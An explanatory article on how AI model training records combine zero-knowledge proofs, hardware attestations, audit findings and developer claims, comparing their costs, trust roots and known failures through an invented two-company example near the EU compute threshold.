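# Model training records that mix proved, attested, audited and claimed stages

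## Why one training history carries several kinds of evidence

A model training record lists, in order, the computations that produced an artificial intelligence (AI) model's weights, together with the evidence for each computation. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Customers, regulators and other developers can use the record to check statements about the model, such as that its training stayed below a legal limit on computing or did not use a certain data set. The kind of evidence usually varies within a record. One computation may have a mathematical proof, another may have a report signed by a chip or an auditor's conclusion, and many may have only the developer's claim.

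### From random weights to a deployed model

Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, write the step in a form that simplifies to

θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, ∇L(θₜ; xₜ), ηₜ, sₜ)

where θₜ stands for the weights at step t and xₜ for the batch of examples that the model sees at that step. The loss L measures how badly the model does on the batch, and its gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The optimiser, Opt, moves the weights the other way, by an amount that depends on the learning rate ηₜ and on the running state sₜ that it keeps from earlier steps.

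A language model usually goes through this loop several times, with different data. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Continued pretraining does the same on new text, perhaps in a new language or from a specialist field. In preference tuning, people or another model judge which of two answers is better, and training makes answers like the better one more likely. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a narrower job with examples of that job done well. Liang and colleagues point out that the mathematics changes little between these stages. The loop stays the same, but pretraining counts the prediction error on every token, supervised fine-tuning counts it only on the response, and preference methods use a different loss.

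Each of these episodes starts with one set of weights and produces another, so they can all be recorded in the same way. A *checkpoint* is a set of weights saved at one point in training. A *stage* is one recorded step that turns an input checkpoint into an output checkpoint, whether it contains a single update or a million. The *lineage* is the recorded sequence of checkpoints and stages that leads to a deployed model. It can be drawn as a graph with checkpoints as nodes and stages as edges. A *junction* is a point where the record lists the output of one stage as the input of the next.

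Different companies often run different stages of training. A developer with thousands of chips pretrains a base model and releases or licenses the weights, and a smaller firm adapts them. The smaller firm can log its own stage in full, but it knows only what the developer chose to publish about the earlier ones.

A common way to adapt somebody else's model is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights frozen. For each weight matrix W it adapts, the firm trains two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W, and adds that product to W. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have an inner dimension of 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The trained matrices are called the adapter, and the deployed model is the base plus the adapter.

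### Commitments, signatures and the evidence behind a stage

A record can use a *commitment* to refer to a checkpoint that its owner wants to keep secret. A commitment is a short cryptographic value that fixes a piece of data, such as all the weights of a model, without revealing it. Whoever publishes a commitment cannot later produce different weights that match it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe it as a fingerprint that the owner can later "open" at chosen positions, proving that the values shown there belong to the committed data.

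A signer computes a *digital signature* on a message with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A false statement can still carry a valid signature. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype training service, uses signatures to record a training history. It runs the training itself, takes hashes (short digests) of the files involved, and signs a bill of materials that lists them. It accepts only pre-approved workflows, because a user free to run any code during training could falsify the record before the service signed it. So far, these workflows cover simple classification and regression models.

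In a *zero-knowledge proof*, one party, the prover, convinces another that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. To prove a statement about a computation, the prover first rewrites the computation as a large set of algebraic constraints. A matrix multiplication, for example, becomes many small multiply-and-add conditions. The prover then shows that it knows values for every intermediate quantity that satisfy all the constraints. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a false statement passes the check with only negligible probability.

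Two uses of this tool matter for a lineage. A *process proof* shows that a declared training computation turned one committed checkpoint into the next. An *outcome proof* shows that a committed checkpoint has a stated property, however it was trained. Liang and colleagues' system produces outcome proofs. The trainer commits to the weights, an auditor then picks test sequences, and the trainer proves the committed model's score on them. Because the commitment comes first, the trainer cannot fit the model to the test sequences.

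A *trusted execution environment* is a protected region of hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists its protections on current machines: memory encrypted with keys that the machine's operator never holds, detection of tampering with that memory, and a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. A *hardware attestation* is a report, signed by the chip, of which code ran in the protected environment and, if the designers provided for this, on which inputs.

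The signature on a chip's attestation report can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how this works for graphics processors (GPUs) made by NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips. Each GPU leaves the factory with a secret identity key fused into it. The GPU derives another key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses that key to sign its reports. A chain of five certificates connects the signing key to NVIDIA's self-signed root certificate. NVIDIA is therefore a *trust root* of the report, meaning a party, device or mathematical assumption that must be relied on for the evidence to count.

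An *audit finding* is a conclusion by an independent party who examined records, systems or people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes staff interviews and whistleblower programmes among the ways to check what a developer reports, and notes that these need no new technology. The remaining kind of evidence is the *developer claim*, a statement, signed or unsigned, that rests only on the word of the party that trained the model.

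### What it costs to prove training

Process proofs take so much computation that even a careful developer would find it hard to attach one to every stage of training. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) observe that existing protocols prove every iteration, so the prover's work rises in proportion to the number of iterations.

Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, shows how long it can take to prove training. It was tested on VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters (individual weights), in batches of 16 images. The preprint reports 22 minutes of proving per iteration, while Liang and colleagues put the figure at about 15. Even at 15 minutes, one pass over 50,000 images, or 3,125 iterations, would take about a month to prove. However long the training ran, the finished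 proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes a tenth of a second to verify.

*zkDL* (2023) reports a faster time than Kaizen, under a second per update, for a different network that also has 10 million parameters. But that is tiny for a language model, and the published process proofs for language models cover only fine-tuning with adapters. Xia and colleagues call this the natural place to start, because the large base model stays fixed and only the small adapter changes.

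The best-documented case is VeriLoRA, which Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced under its earlier name in *zkLoRA*. Proving one fine-tuning step on a batch of one example takes 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Producing the commitments takes another 156 to 554 seconds, and checking the proof takes under four seconds. For the slowest of the six models tested, the prover needs more than 13 minutes per step, or over nine days for a thousand steps if it must make new commitments for each one.

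Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on VeriLoRA, estimate that proving a training step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers very fast, whereas proofs of this type use numbers about 256 bits wide. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. For one step on a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory, so a single 80-gigabyte chip has to process the layers one at a time. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report a faster 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, but the figure is hard to compare because Xia and colleagues could not find the model size it applies to.

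Protected hardware adds far less overhead. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai trained the same models with the protection on and off, on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Protection made training 11 to 13 percent slower in the standard 16-bit number format and 24 percent slower in a more compact 8-bit one. All of the slowdown came from encrypting traffic between chips. They did not measure training across several machines. There is reason to expect a larger slowdown there, because protected mode currently blocks direct transfers between a network card and GPU memory, which large pretraining runs depend on.

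In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a frontier pretraining run can be proved, and that the prohibitive overhead comes from only one way of doing it. Under their design, the trainer commits in advance to the data, the architecture and the starting weights. During the run, it publishes commitments to selected intermediate values, while a separate device records hashes of the traffic between machines. An auditor then challenges steps at random. For each challenged step, the trainer repeats the computation and proves, in zero knowledge, that the results match its commitments and the device's records.

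By one estimate, all this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters), or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Earlier work cited with that estimate put the overhead at around 500,000 times.

That estimate covers only the training side and excludes proof generation. Most of it is the overhead of making the computation exactly repeatable, which the authors take from tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. No one has built the full system. The authors describe their target values as "not yet measured", expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months, and list thirteen open problems. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, which many developers use for preference tuning, and mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token.

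*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer method that needs less computation. It takes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays about 1 percent of the updates, chosen at random. Training a 2-billion-parameter model this way took at most 19 percent longer. The result is statistical evidence, not a zero-knowledge proof. If a trainer falsified 300 updates, the replays would miss all of them about 5 percent of the time. If the trainer falsified ten, the replays would miss all of them about 90 percent of the time, though in either case the fingerprints might still reveal the falsification. The working version also relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and it assumes the trainer cannot forge that program.

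A developer also can't easily make up for missing evidence later. To answer a challenge about a step of a past run, it needs either the weights from that step or everything required to repeat the run exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put one snapshot of a 405-billion-parameter model at 810 gigabytes, and ordinary GPU training does not give bit-for-bit identical results when repeated. A base model trained two years ago without these preparations will probably never have a process proof, however little computation proofs come to require.

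### An invented example

In this invented example, Company A pretrains a base model, continues pretraining it on protected hardware, and then tunes it on preferences. Company B fine-tunes a low-rank adapter for the tuned model and deploys the model and adapter together. "Operations" are floating-point operations, the usual measure of training computation, and W₀ to W₄ are the checkpoints.

| Stage | Company | Checkpoints | Operations | Share of total | Evidence |
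|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A | W₀ → W₁ | 9×10²⁴ | 94.5% | Developer claim |
| Continued pretraining | A | W₁ → W₂ | 5×10²³ | 5.3% | Hardware attestation |
| Preference tuning | A | W₂ → W₃ | 2×10²² | 0.2% | Audit finding |
| Adapter fine-tuning | B | W₃ → W₄ | 10²¹ | 0.01% | Process proof |

The proving overheads above explain much of this pattern. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that proving takes a thousand times as long as training at every stage, as it does for VeriLoRA. Company B's proof would then occupy its chips for as long as 10²⁴ operations of ordinary training, or a ninth of the time pretraining took. Proving the preference tuning would take more than twice as long as pretraining did, and proving the pretraining would take a thousand times as long. A real firm would more likely prove a much smaller run than the one company B proved.

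The example is also generous to company A's attested stage. A machine with eight chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need about two years for 5×10²³ operations. Company A must therefore have spread the work over many protected machines, and the slowdown from protection at that scale is still unmeasured. An audit is a natural choice for the preference tuning because much of what matters there happened outside the computer, such as how the company recruited its raters and what it told them to prefer.

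The four stages total 9.52×10²⁴ operations. If company A reported its pretraining correctly, the model is about 5 percent below the 10²⁵ threshold that the European Union's AI Act sets for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

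## What a proof, an attestation, an audit and a claim each establish

Company A's model stays below the European threshold only if four operation counts are right, and each count rests on a different kind of evidence. These kinds differ in the statement they support, their trust roots, the cheating they would stop and the ways they have failed.

### The relation behind a process proof

Company B publishes three commitments with its proof: c_in for the weights it started from, c_data for its training data and c_out for the weights it ended with. It also publishes the procedure P, which covers the architecture, the loss, the optimiser and its settings, the order of the batches and the number of steps. The proof shows that company B knows weights W_in and W_out, data D and random values r₁, r₂ and r₃ that satisfy four equations:

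Com(W_in; r₁) = c_in

Com(D; r₂) = c_data

Com(W_out; r₃) = c_out

P(W_in, D) = W_out

The function Com computes a commitment. The random values stop an outsider from confirming a guess at the weights by committing to that guess.

Company B has to show that it knows these values, because showing only that they exist would establish nothing. In the type of commitment that Liang and colleagues use, every commitment matches every possible set of weights for some choice of random value, so suitable values always exist. The verifier is protected because nobody with realistic computing power can find two different sets of weights for the same commitment.

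P fixes the size of the model and the number of steps, so anyone can calculate how many operations the run took. The figure of 10²¹ in company B's row therefore follows from the proved statement. That figure covers only the run that produced W₄, and company B may have abandoned five others. The equations also fix the bytes of the training data, but they don't establish where the data came from or whether company B had a licence for it.

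For a proof, the adversary is the developer, who can run any program on any machine. The verifier doesn't have to trust the developer's hardware or staff, but does have to trust a set of mathematical assumptions and the software that turns P into constraints and checks the result.

The verifier's checks use random challenges, so a cheating prover has a small chance of passing them. The *soundness error* is an upper limit on that chance. Liang and colleagues bound it for their system by adding the error of each part of the circuit, the error of the steps that open commitments, and the chance that the prover can compute discrete logarithms, which is far beyond ordinary computers at this size. For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the total is about 2⁻¹²⁷. A cheating prover who made a trillion attempts every second for the age of the universe would have about a three in a billion chance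 of succeeding. A large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms, so a record that has to last for decades may need a different type of proof.

### Faults in circuits and proof software

That bound assumes that the constraints express the intended relation and that the software enforces all of them. Developers have often got this wrong. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collected 141 vulnerabilities reported between 2018 and 2024 in systems that use a common type of compact proof. Of these, 124 would have let a prover pass off a false statement as true. Of the 141, 99 were in the circuits, and 95 of those were missing or inadequate constraints, which let the circuit accept values that an honest computation would never produce. Most of the reports came from security audits, and many of the faults had no demonstrated exploit.

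*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenVM, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that proves the execution of ordinary programs so that nobody has to write constraints by hand. OpenVM split certain constants into a low piece, from 0 to 255, and a high piece, from 0 to 15, and recombined them as low + 256 × high. The constant −1, for example, is stored as 4,095, or 255 + 256 × 15. But the circuit did not check that the high piece stayed below 16. A prover could enter 31 instead of 15, the circuit would then use 8,191, and the proof of a false computation would pass.

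Ordinary testing rarely exposes such a fault, because an honest prover supplies the right values and gets the right answer. A tester has to supply false intermediate values and check whether the constraints accept them. Wen and colleagues automated this for six virtual machines in production and found 14 new faults of all kinds, which the developers have patched. On a benchmark of 37 known faults, their tool detected 25, compared with 5 for the previous best tool.

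That earlier tool, *Arguzz* (2025), found 11 faults. Three of them let a prover cheat, and RISC Zero's developers paid a $50,000 bounty for the one in their virtual machine. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a similar search of four toolchains for writing proof programs, which found 13 faults, seven affecting soundness. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports that an AI auditor then found a critical fault in one of OpenVM's libraries. The developers fixed it in version 1.6.0. The fault affected only programs that used that library, so anyone who relies on an older OpenVM proof needs to know which version produced it and which libraries the program used.

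In February 2026, a thief took about $5,000 from a payment service called Veil, in the first known theft from a live zero-knowledge system. According to zkSecurity's *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* (2026), Veil's developers had skipped one step when they generated the system's public parameters, which let anyone forge a proof of anything. The same step was missing at Foom, a much larger lottery application, where friendly hackers withdrew the money before thieves could. zkSecurity admits in *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* that its own audits could have missed this fault, because clients often don't share their deployment scripts.

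A forged proof may also leave no trace, because the verifier receives only the proof, and a forged one passes the same checks as a genuine one. Zcash, a private digital currency, had a flaw in its original proof system that could have let an attacker create unlimited coins. An upgrade removed the flaw, but nobody knows whether anyone had exploited it.

Machine-learning circuits need many checks of the kind that OpenVM lacked. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains how these circuits handle division. The circuit cannot divide v by B directly, so the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the circuit checks that v = qB + r and that r lies between 0 and B − 1. For v = 1,000 and B = 16, the correct values are q = 62 and r = 8. Without the check on r, a prover could enter q = 0 and r = 1,000, changing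 a layer's output.

Proofs take a lot of computation, so developers have a strong reason to remove checks. Xue and colleagues removed up to 48.7 percent of the constraints in their test circuits, which cut proving time by up to 72.8 percent. Their tool removes a check only when the remaining constraints imply it, because a careless removal would let someone forge a proof. Their circuits cover only inference, meaning the use of a trained model. A training circuit also includes the gradient computation and the optimiser, so there are more places where a check could be missing.

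How much to doubt a real process proof therefore depends far more on how thoroughly people have examined the circuit, the setup and the verifier than on the figure of 2⁻¹²⁷.

### Integers in the proof, floating point on the chip

Even a flawless proof may describe a slightly different computation from the one that ran. Training on GPUs uses floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and so can represent very small changes to small weights. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the frameworks that Xue and colleagues studied represent a real number x by the integer closest to x·2ˢ, where s sets the precision.

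Suppose that s is 16, so that neighbouring values are about 0.000015 apart, and that each update should raise a weight of 0.05 by 0.000005. In 32-bit floating point, a thousand such updates raise the weight by 0.005. In the integer version, each update rounds to zero, so the weight never changes. A competent designer would choose a finer scale, but every step would still have some rounding difference, which would carry into later steps.

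A developer can close this gap by deploying the weights produced by the integer computation. If it instead trains in floating point and proves an integer version alongside, the fourth equation holds only for the integer weights. Somebody then has to measure how far the deployed weights differ from them and how much the difference affects the model's behaviour.

### Outcome proofs and zkLLMPoT

An outcome proof has a much smaller relation. The title of Liang and colleagues' paper on zkLLMPoT, from October 2026, calls it a "proof of training", but its circuit contains no training at all. It proves

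v = L(f(θ, S))

where θ stands for the committed weights, S for a set of test sequences, f for the model's ordinary forward computation, L for a way of scoring the result and v for the score.

The order of events keeps the trainer from fitting the model to the test. The auditor first decides how to score the model and which scores are acceptable. The trainer then turns the architecture and the scoring rule into a fixed circuit and commits to the model's parameters θ. The auditor reveals the test data S only after this commitment. The trainer runs the model on S, commits to the intermediate values and proves the computation layer by layer. The auditor accepts if every check passes and the score v falls in the agreed range.

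The scoring rule could be the difference in loss between texts about two groups of people, as a test of fairness. It could also be the loss on one particular document, where an unusually low value suggests that the model memorised it. This is the closest an outcome proof comes to evidence about training data, but it is inconclusive. A low loss may only mean that the document is easy to predict, and a high loss would not show that the trainer left it out.

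Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. The trainer also spends 138 to 206 seconds committing to the weights of the smaller models, once per checkpoint. These timings cover only the main operations, which the researchers timed separately on synthetic integers with the dimensions of real models and then added up. For larger models, they estimated part of the time from fitted curves. A complete proof for a real checkpoint could take longer.

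Each timing is also for a single sequence of 512 tokens. The proof establishes the model's score on that sequence, but a conclusion about its general ability also needs a statistical argument. If the losses on individual tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 3 nats (the usual unit of loss), the average over 511 predictions has a standard error of about 0.13 nats. Liang and colleagues cite published cases in which adapting a model to a specialist field cut its loss by about 0.3 nats, so one sequence would distinguish the adapted model from the original only modestly well. An auditor would want many sequences, and the proving time would rise with their number.

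The system also proves the score of an integer copy of the weights. Using a copy matters less here than in a process proof, because rounding errors accumulate little over a single evaluation, and Liang and colleagues argue that their number format can represent differences much smaller than 0.3 nats.

An outcome proof doesn't show how a model was made. If one company trained a model on licensed text and another stole the finished file, both could prove the same score for the same weights. Liang and colleagues warn against reading such a proof as a guarantee of provenance. An outcome proof for W₄ could show that the model predicts medical text well, but the score would be the same whether pretraining took 9×10²⁴ operations or twice that. A process proof can show that company B followed its procedure exactly, but not that the procedure produced a good model.

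### Hardware attestations

Developers often publish facts about a model in a model card and facts about its training data in a datasheet. Readers normally have to take the provider's word for both. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) groups such documents as *property cards* and shows how a trusted execution environment can back up their entries.

The process starts with measurement. As the protected environment is set up, the system hashes the code that will run there, including the training scripts and the machine-learning library they call. The training program then hashes each input file while reading it, because the host machine could swap a file between an earlier hash and the read. When training ends, the program hashes the finished model.

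The protected environment next obtains a signed report that binds the hash of the code to the hashes of the model, its architecture, the training configuration and the data. A reader verifies the report by checking its signature against the manufacturer's certificates, then looking up the hash of the code in a list of approved programs. Each program on the list may certify only certain entries, so a program approved only for measuring accuracy cannot certify how a model was trained.

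An attestation shows that a genuine chip ran a program with a given hash, and that the program reported the stated inputs and output. Someone has to read the source code to check whether the program trains a model as the record describes. Duddu and colleagues therefore rely on two trust roots, the chip's manufacturer and a set of certifiers. Certifiers can approve programs and vouch for facts that no computation could establish, such as where a data set came from.

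Laminator's training report covers models trained from scratch, so for company A's continued pretraining it would also need to include the hash of W₁. Duddu and colleagues tested the method on an Intel processor with models of 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters, far smaller than company A's. At any model size, the method should keep one advantage over a process proof, because the chip attests to the floating-point run that produced the deployed weights rather than to an integer version of that run.

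Laminator is designed to work even if the developer controls everything on the machine outside the protected environment, including the operating system, but mistakes in the approved program can still make it fail. The software Laminator uses also lets a developer list some files as readable without an integrity check. If training data came in through such a file and the program did not hash it, the report would not cover that data.

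In 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *Poster: TEE.fail* that a person with physical access to a current server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the secret keys used to sign Intel's attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report about a run that never happened, and the report will pass verification as coming from a fully updated machine. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation check for GPUs while running the workload without protection. Intel and AMD issued advisories, but SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that they consider attacks requiring physical access outside what their products defend against.

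This exclusion is a large one for training records because the developer often owns the machines. If company A ran its continued pretraining in its own data centre, the attestation protects readers against an outside hacker or a rogue administrator without physical access, but much less against company A itself. Chuang and colleagues expect the weakness to last because Intel has indicated that it cannot fix current processors with an update. They describe two remedies now coming into use. One is to check that the hardware sits in a secure cloud data centre, and the other is to accept reports only from processors on a list of those known to be in safe places. Either would make company A's report more convincing, but would also add the data centre's operator to the trust roots.

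### Audit findings

How much an audit finding establishes depends on what the auditor could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. The levels are designed for audits of whole companies, but the differences in access apply equally to an audit of one training stage.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the audit can miss |
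|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model; written statements about training; some interviews | Undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training logs; part of the training data; records of computing use; interviews across departments | Undisclosed training runs; problems in records outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
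| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; detailed logs and computing accounts; any employee, process or decision | Compromised monitoring or chips; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the infrastructure; inspections at short notice; several independent audit teams | Evasion methods that the designers never thought of |

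At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements, including those about training, without verifying them. An AAL-1 finding that pretraining took 9×10²⁴ operations would therefore be little more than a developer claim. The auditor's own tests at this level concern the finished model's behaviour, so they are closer to an outcome proof than to a process proof.

AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor sees direct evidence of training. For company A's preference tuning, the auditor could compare sampled logs with records of computing use, read some of the preference data and ask staff whether they followed the written instructions. These checks should catch carelessness and gaps between policy and practice. They would probably miss a second tuning run that the company set out to hide, because the auditor assumes that the sample is representative and that the company is not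 actively deceiving anyone.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits account for deliberate deception, partly by using other kinds of evidence described here. Brundage and colleagues list cryptographic "proof of training" among the inputs to AAL-3, and hardware attestation among the methods of AAL-4. An AAL-4 audit also includes destructive tests of sample chips and unannounced visits to data centres, which would help against the physical attacks that attestation alone does not stop. Nobody can yet perform either audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

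They estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, about $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels, though they call these estimates very uncertain. A large developer could easily afford an AAL-2 audit of a tuning stage. A small firm with one adapter probably could not, which is another reason company B might prefer to prove a short run.

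Trust in an audit finding depends on the auditor's competence and independence, and independence is hard to secure when the company pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the industry. At AAL-3, they want the auditor's funding to come from a source other than the company. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they say the auditor should draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a company could get a better audit report by withholding its worst records.

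### Re-execution and spot checks

An auditor can also repeat part of the training and compare results, which gives stronger evidence than reading logs but weaker than a process proof. The developer hands over a saved checkpoint, the data for the next few hundred steps and the code. The auditor runs those steps and checks whether they lead to the next saved checkpoint. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the weights or data, though they call such a facility "a tall order".

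If the developer falsified k steps of a run and the auditor replays a randomly chosen fraction q of all the steps, the chance of missing every falsified step is about (1 − q)ᵏ. Setting q to 1 percent gives the miss rates for Liu and Sharma's replays. Spot checks are therefore likely to catch a developer who invented much of a run but likely to miss one who slipped in a few steps on forbidden data. If only one step is false, the auditor would have to replay 95 percent of the run to have a 95 percent chance of catching it.

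Ordinary GPU training does not repeat exactly, so the auditor also has to allow some difference in the weights, and a careful cheat can try to stay within that allowance. One solution is to make the computation exactly repeatable, which slows it down. Another is to check short segments, so that differences have little time to build up.

Replaying even a small share of a large run takes a lot of computation. One percent of company A's pretraining is 9×10²² operations, or 90 times company B's whole fine-tuning run. The auditor must also see the weights and data, which a zero-knowledge proof would keep private. Re-execution convinces only the party that carried it out. Everyone else receives that party's report, so in a training record the result is an audit finding with unusually good support. Anyone with the verification software can check a process proof. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and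 colleagues is meant to combine spot checks with proofs of this kind.

### Developer claims and what a signature adds

For most large pretraining runs, the only evidence is the developer's own statement. If company A signs its statement about pretraining, the signature protects readers against outsiders who forge a statement in its name or alter a real one, as long as company A has kept its private key safe and readers have the right public key. The signature doesn't protect readers against a false statement by company A itself. A signature on "pretraining took 9×10²⁴ operations" would still verify if the true number were 9.5×10²⁴, which would put the model just over the European threshold.

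A signature is still useful because company A cannot easily deny the statement later or replace it with a more convenient one. If the company also signs a commitment to W₁ and a third party records the date, the claim is tied to one checkpoint from then on. A regulator or customer who later finds contrary evidence can hold the company accountable for the claim.

How much this deters lying depends on the stakes and the chance of exposure. Suppose a false operation count would save a developer $50 million, but exposure would cost it $200 million in fines and lost business. Lying then pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 25 percent. The chance may well be lower for an old pretraining run, because outsiders cannot replay the run or tell from the finished weights how many operations produced them. Exposure would have to come from an employee, leaked records or computing bills. Whistleblower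 protection and record-keeping rules can therefore make a bare claim more credible.

Reputation works in a similar way. A large company that expects to sell models for years has more to lose from one exposed lie than an anonymous account on a model-sharing site, which can disappear and return under another name. Duddu and colleagues note that malicious parties can spread models through such sites. But reputation offers the least protection when the temptation to lie is strongest, and a company a few percent below a legal threshold has more reason than usual to round its figures down.

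### The kinds of evidence compared

| Evidence | Statement it supports | Trust root | Cheating it resists | Known ways to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof (process) | The declared procedure turned the committed input weights and data into the committed output weights | Cryptographic assumptions; a correct circuit, setup and verifier | Any false statement of the relation by a developer who cannot break the cryptography | Missing constraints; a skipped setup step; integer weights that differ from the deployed ones |
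| Proof (outcome) | The committed weights reach a stated score on given test sequences | Cryptographic assumptions; a correct circuit, setup and verifier | False scores, and fitting the model to the test if the commitment came first | Missing constraints; a skipped setup step; a test too small to support a general conclusion |
| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip ran a program with a known hash, which reported these inputs and outputs | The chip's manufacturer; whoever approved the program; whoever controls access to the machine | A developer or intruder who controls the machine's other software | Extracted signing keys; faults in the program; files that the program did not hash |
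| Audit finding | An auditor with stated access reached a stated conclusion | The auditor's competence and independence | Mostly mistakes and carelessness at AAL-1 and AAL-2; most deliberate deception at AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Hidden training runs; unrepresentative samples; reliance on the company's statements |
| Developer claim | The developer made this statement | The developer's honesty; if signed, also the safety of its key | If signed, forgery or alteration by outsiders | Lies; honest mistakes; a stolen key |

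## Joining stages backed by different kinds of evidence

Company B's process proof shows what company B did to its input weights, but not where those weights came from. Company B could have downloaded them from an anonymous account on a model-sharing site, committed to them as c_in and fine-tuned them as declared, and the proof would still pass. The proof therefore establishes only that if c_in is a commitment to W₃, then c_out is a commitment to W₃ after the declared fine-tuning.

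*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, by Garg, Goel and colleagues, gives an early formal definition of such proofs, which similarly assumes that the trainer committed honestly to its data. The paper's proof is for logistic regression, a simple model that developers sometimes train on the outputs of a large pretrained model. A verifier may want to know that the large model really produced those outputs, and the paper suggests using digital signatures to show this. The large model's developer could sign the trainer's commitment to its data, or it could sign the outputs and the trainer would prove in zero knowledge that it holds valid signatures on them. Either would take much less computation than proving the training.

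In the example, company A would sign c_in as a commitment to W₃. This would connect the two companies' records, but the connection would depend on company A's statement being true. If an employee signed a commitment to the wrong checkpoint, company B's proof would not reveal the mistake.

Two stages with good evidence form a chain only if the output of one is the input of the next. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) built *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* around this requirement and found that few existing systems addressed it. They recommend that each stage's proof take in the previous stage's commitments, check them and end with commitments to that stage's outputs. They advise against a single proof of everything from raw data to the deployed model's answers, partly because each new architecture might need a redesign and partly because a proof system that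 suits training may be slow for other tasks.

### Junctions between two proofs

If company A had also proved its preference tuning, its proof would end with a commitment to W₃, and company B's proof would begin with one. A reader could then check the junction by comparing the two commitments, which are short strings. If they were identical, both proofs would refer to the same weights.

The strings will match only if the companies coordinate. Company A has to give company B the random value from its commitment along with W₃. Otherwise company B must choose its own, and the commitments will differ even though the weights are the same. The commitments will also differ if the companies use different public parameters, or if their proof systems round the weights to integers in different ways. If the commitments differ, someone has to supply an extra proof that both refer to the same model. Balan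 and colleagues say this is possible but may not be efficient.

ZkAudit, the system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), avoids the problem by letting developers link its training proofs directly to its later proofs about the trained model. Balan and colleagues cite it to show that such links are feasible. ZkAudit mainly uses a type of commitment for which 75 participants have already generated public parameters together. If two companies both used those parameters, there would be one less reason for their commitments to differ.

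### Junctions between unlike evidence

Neighbouring stages in the example have different kinds of evidence, so their records identify checkpoints in different ways. The hardware attestation for continued pretraining contains hashes of files. The auditor's report on preference tuning gives a model version, such as "assistant 2.1". Company B's proof contains a polynomial commitment to an integer copy of the weights. This kind of commitment encodes data as a polynomial so that the owner can later prove the polynomial's value at chosen points.

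W₁ is the output of pretraining, which is backed by a developer claim, and the input to the next stage, which is backed by an attestation. If company A's statement about pretraining gives only a product name, readers must trust company A that the chip read the file pretraining produced. If the signed statement includes the hash of W₁, anyone can compare it with the input hash in the attestation. A match shows that both records refer to the same file. But the file's origin is still a developer claim, because only company A's statement connects the file to a pretraining run of 9×10²⁴ operations.

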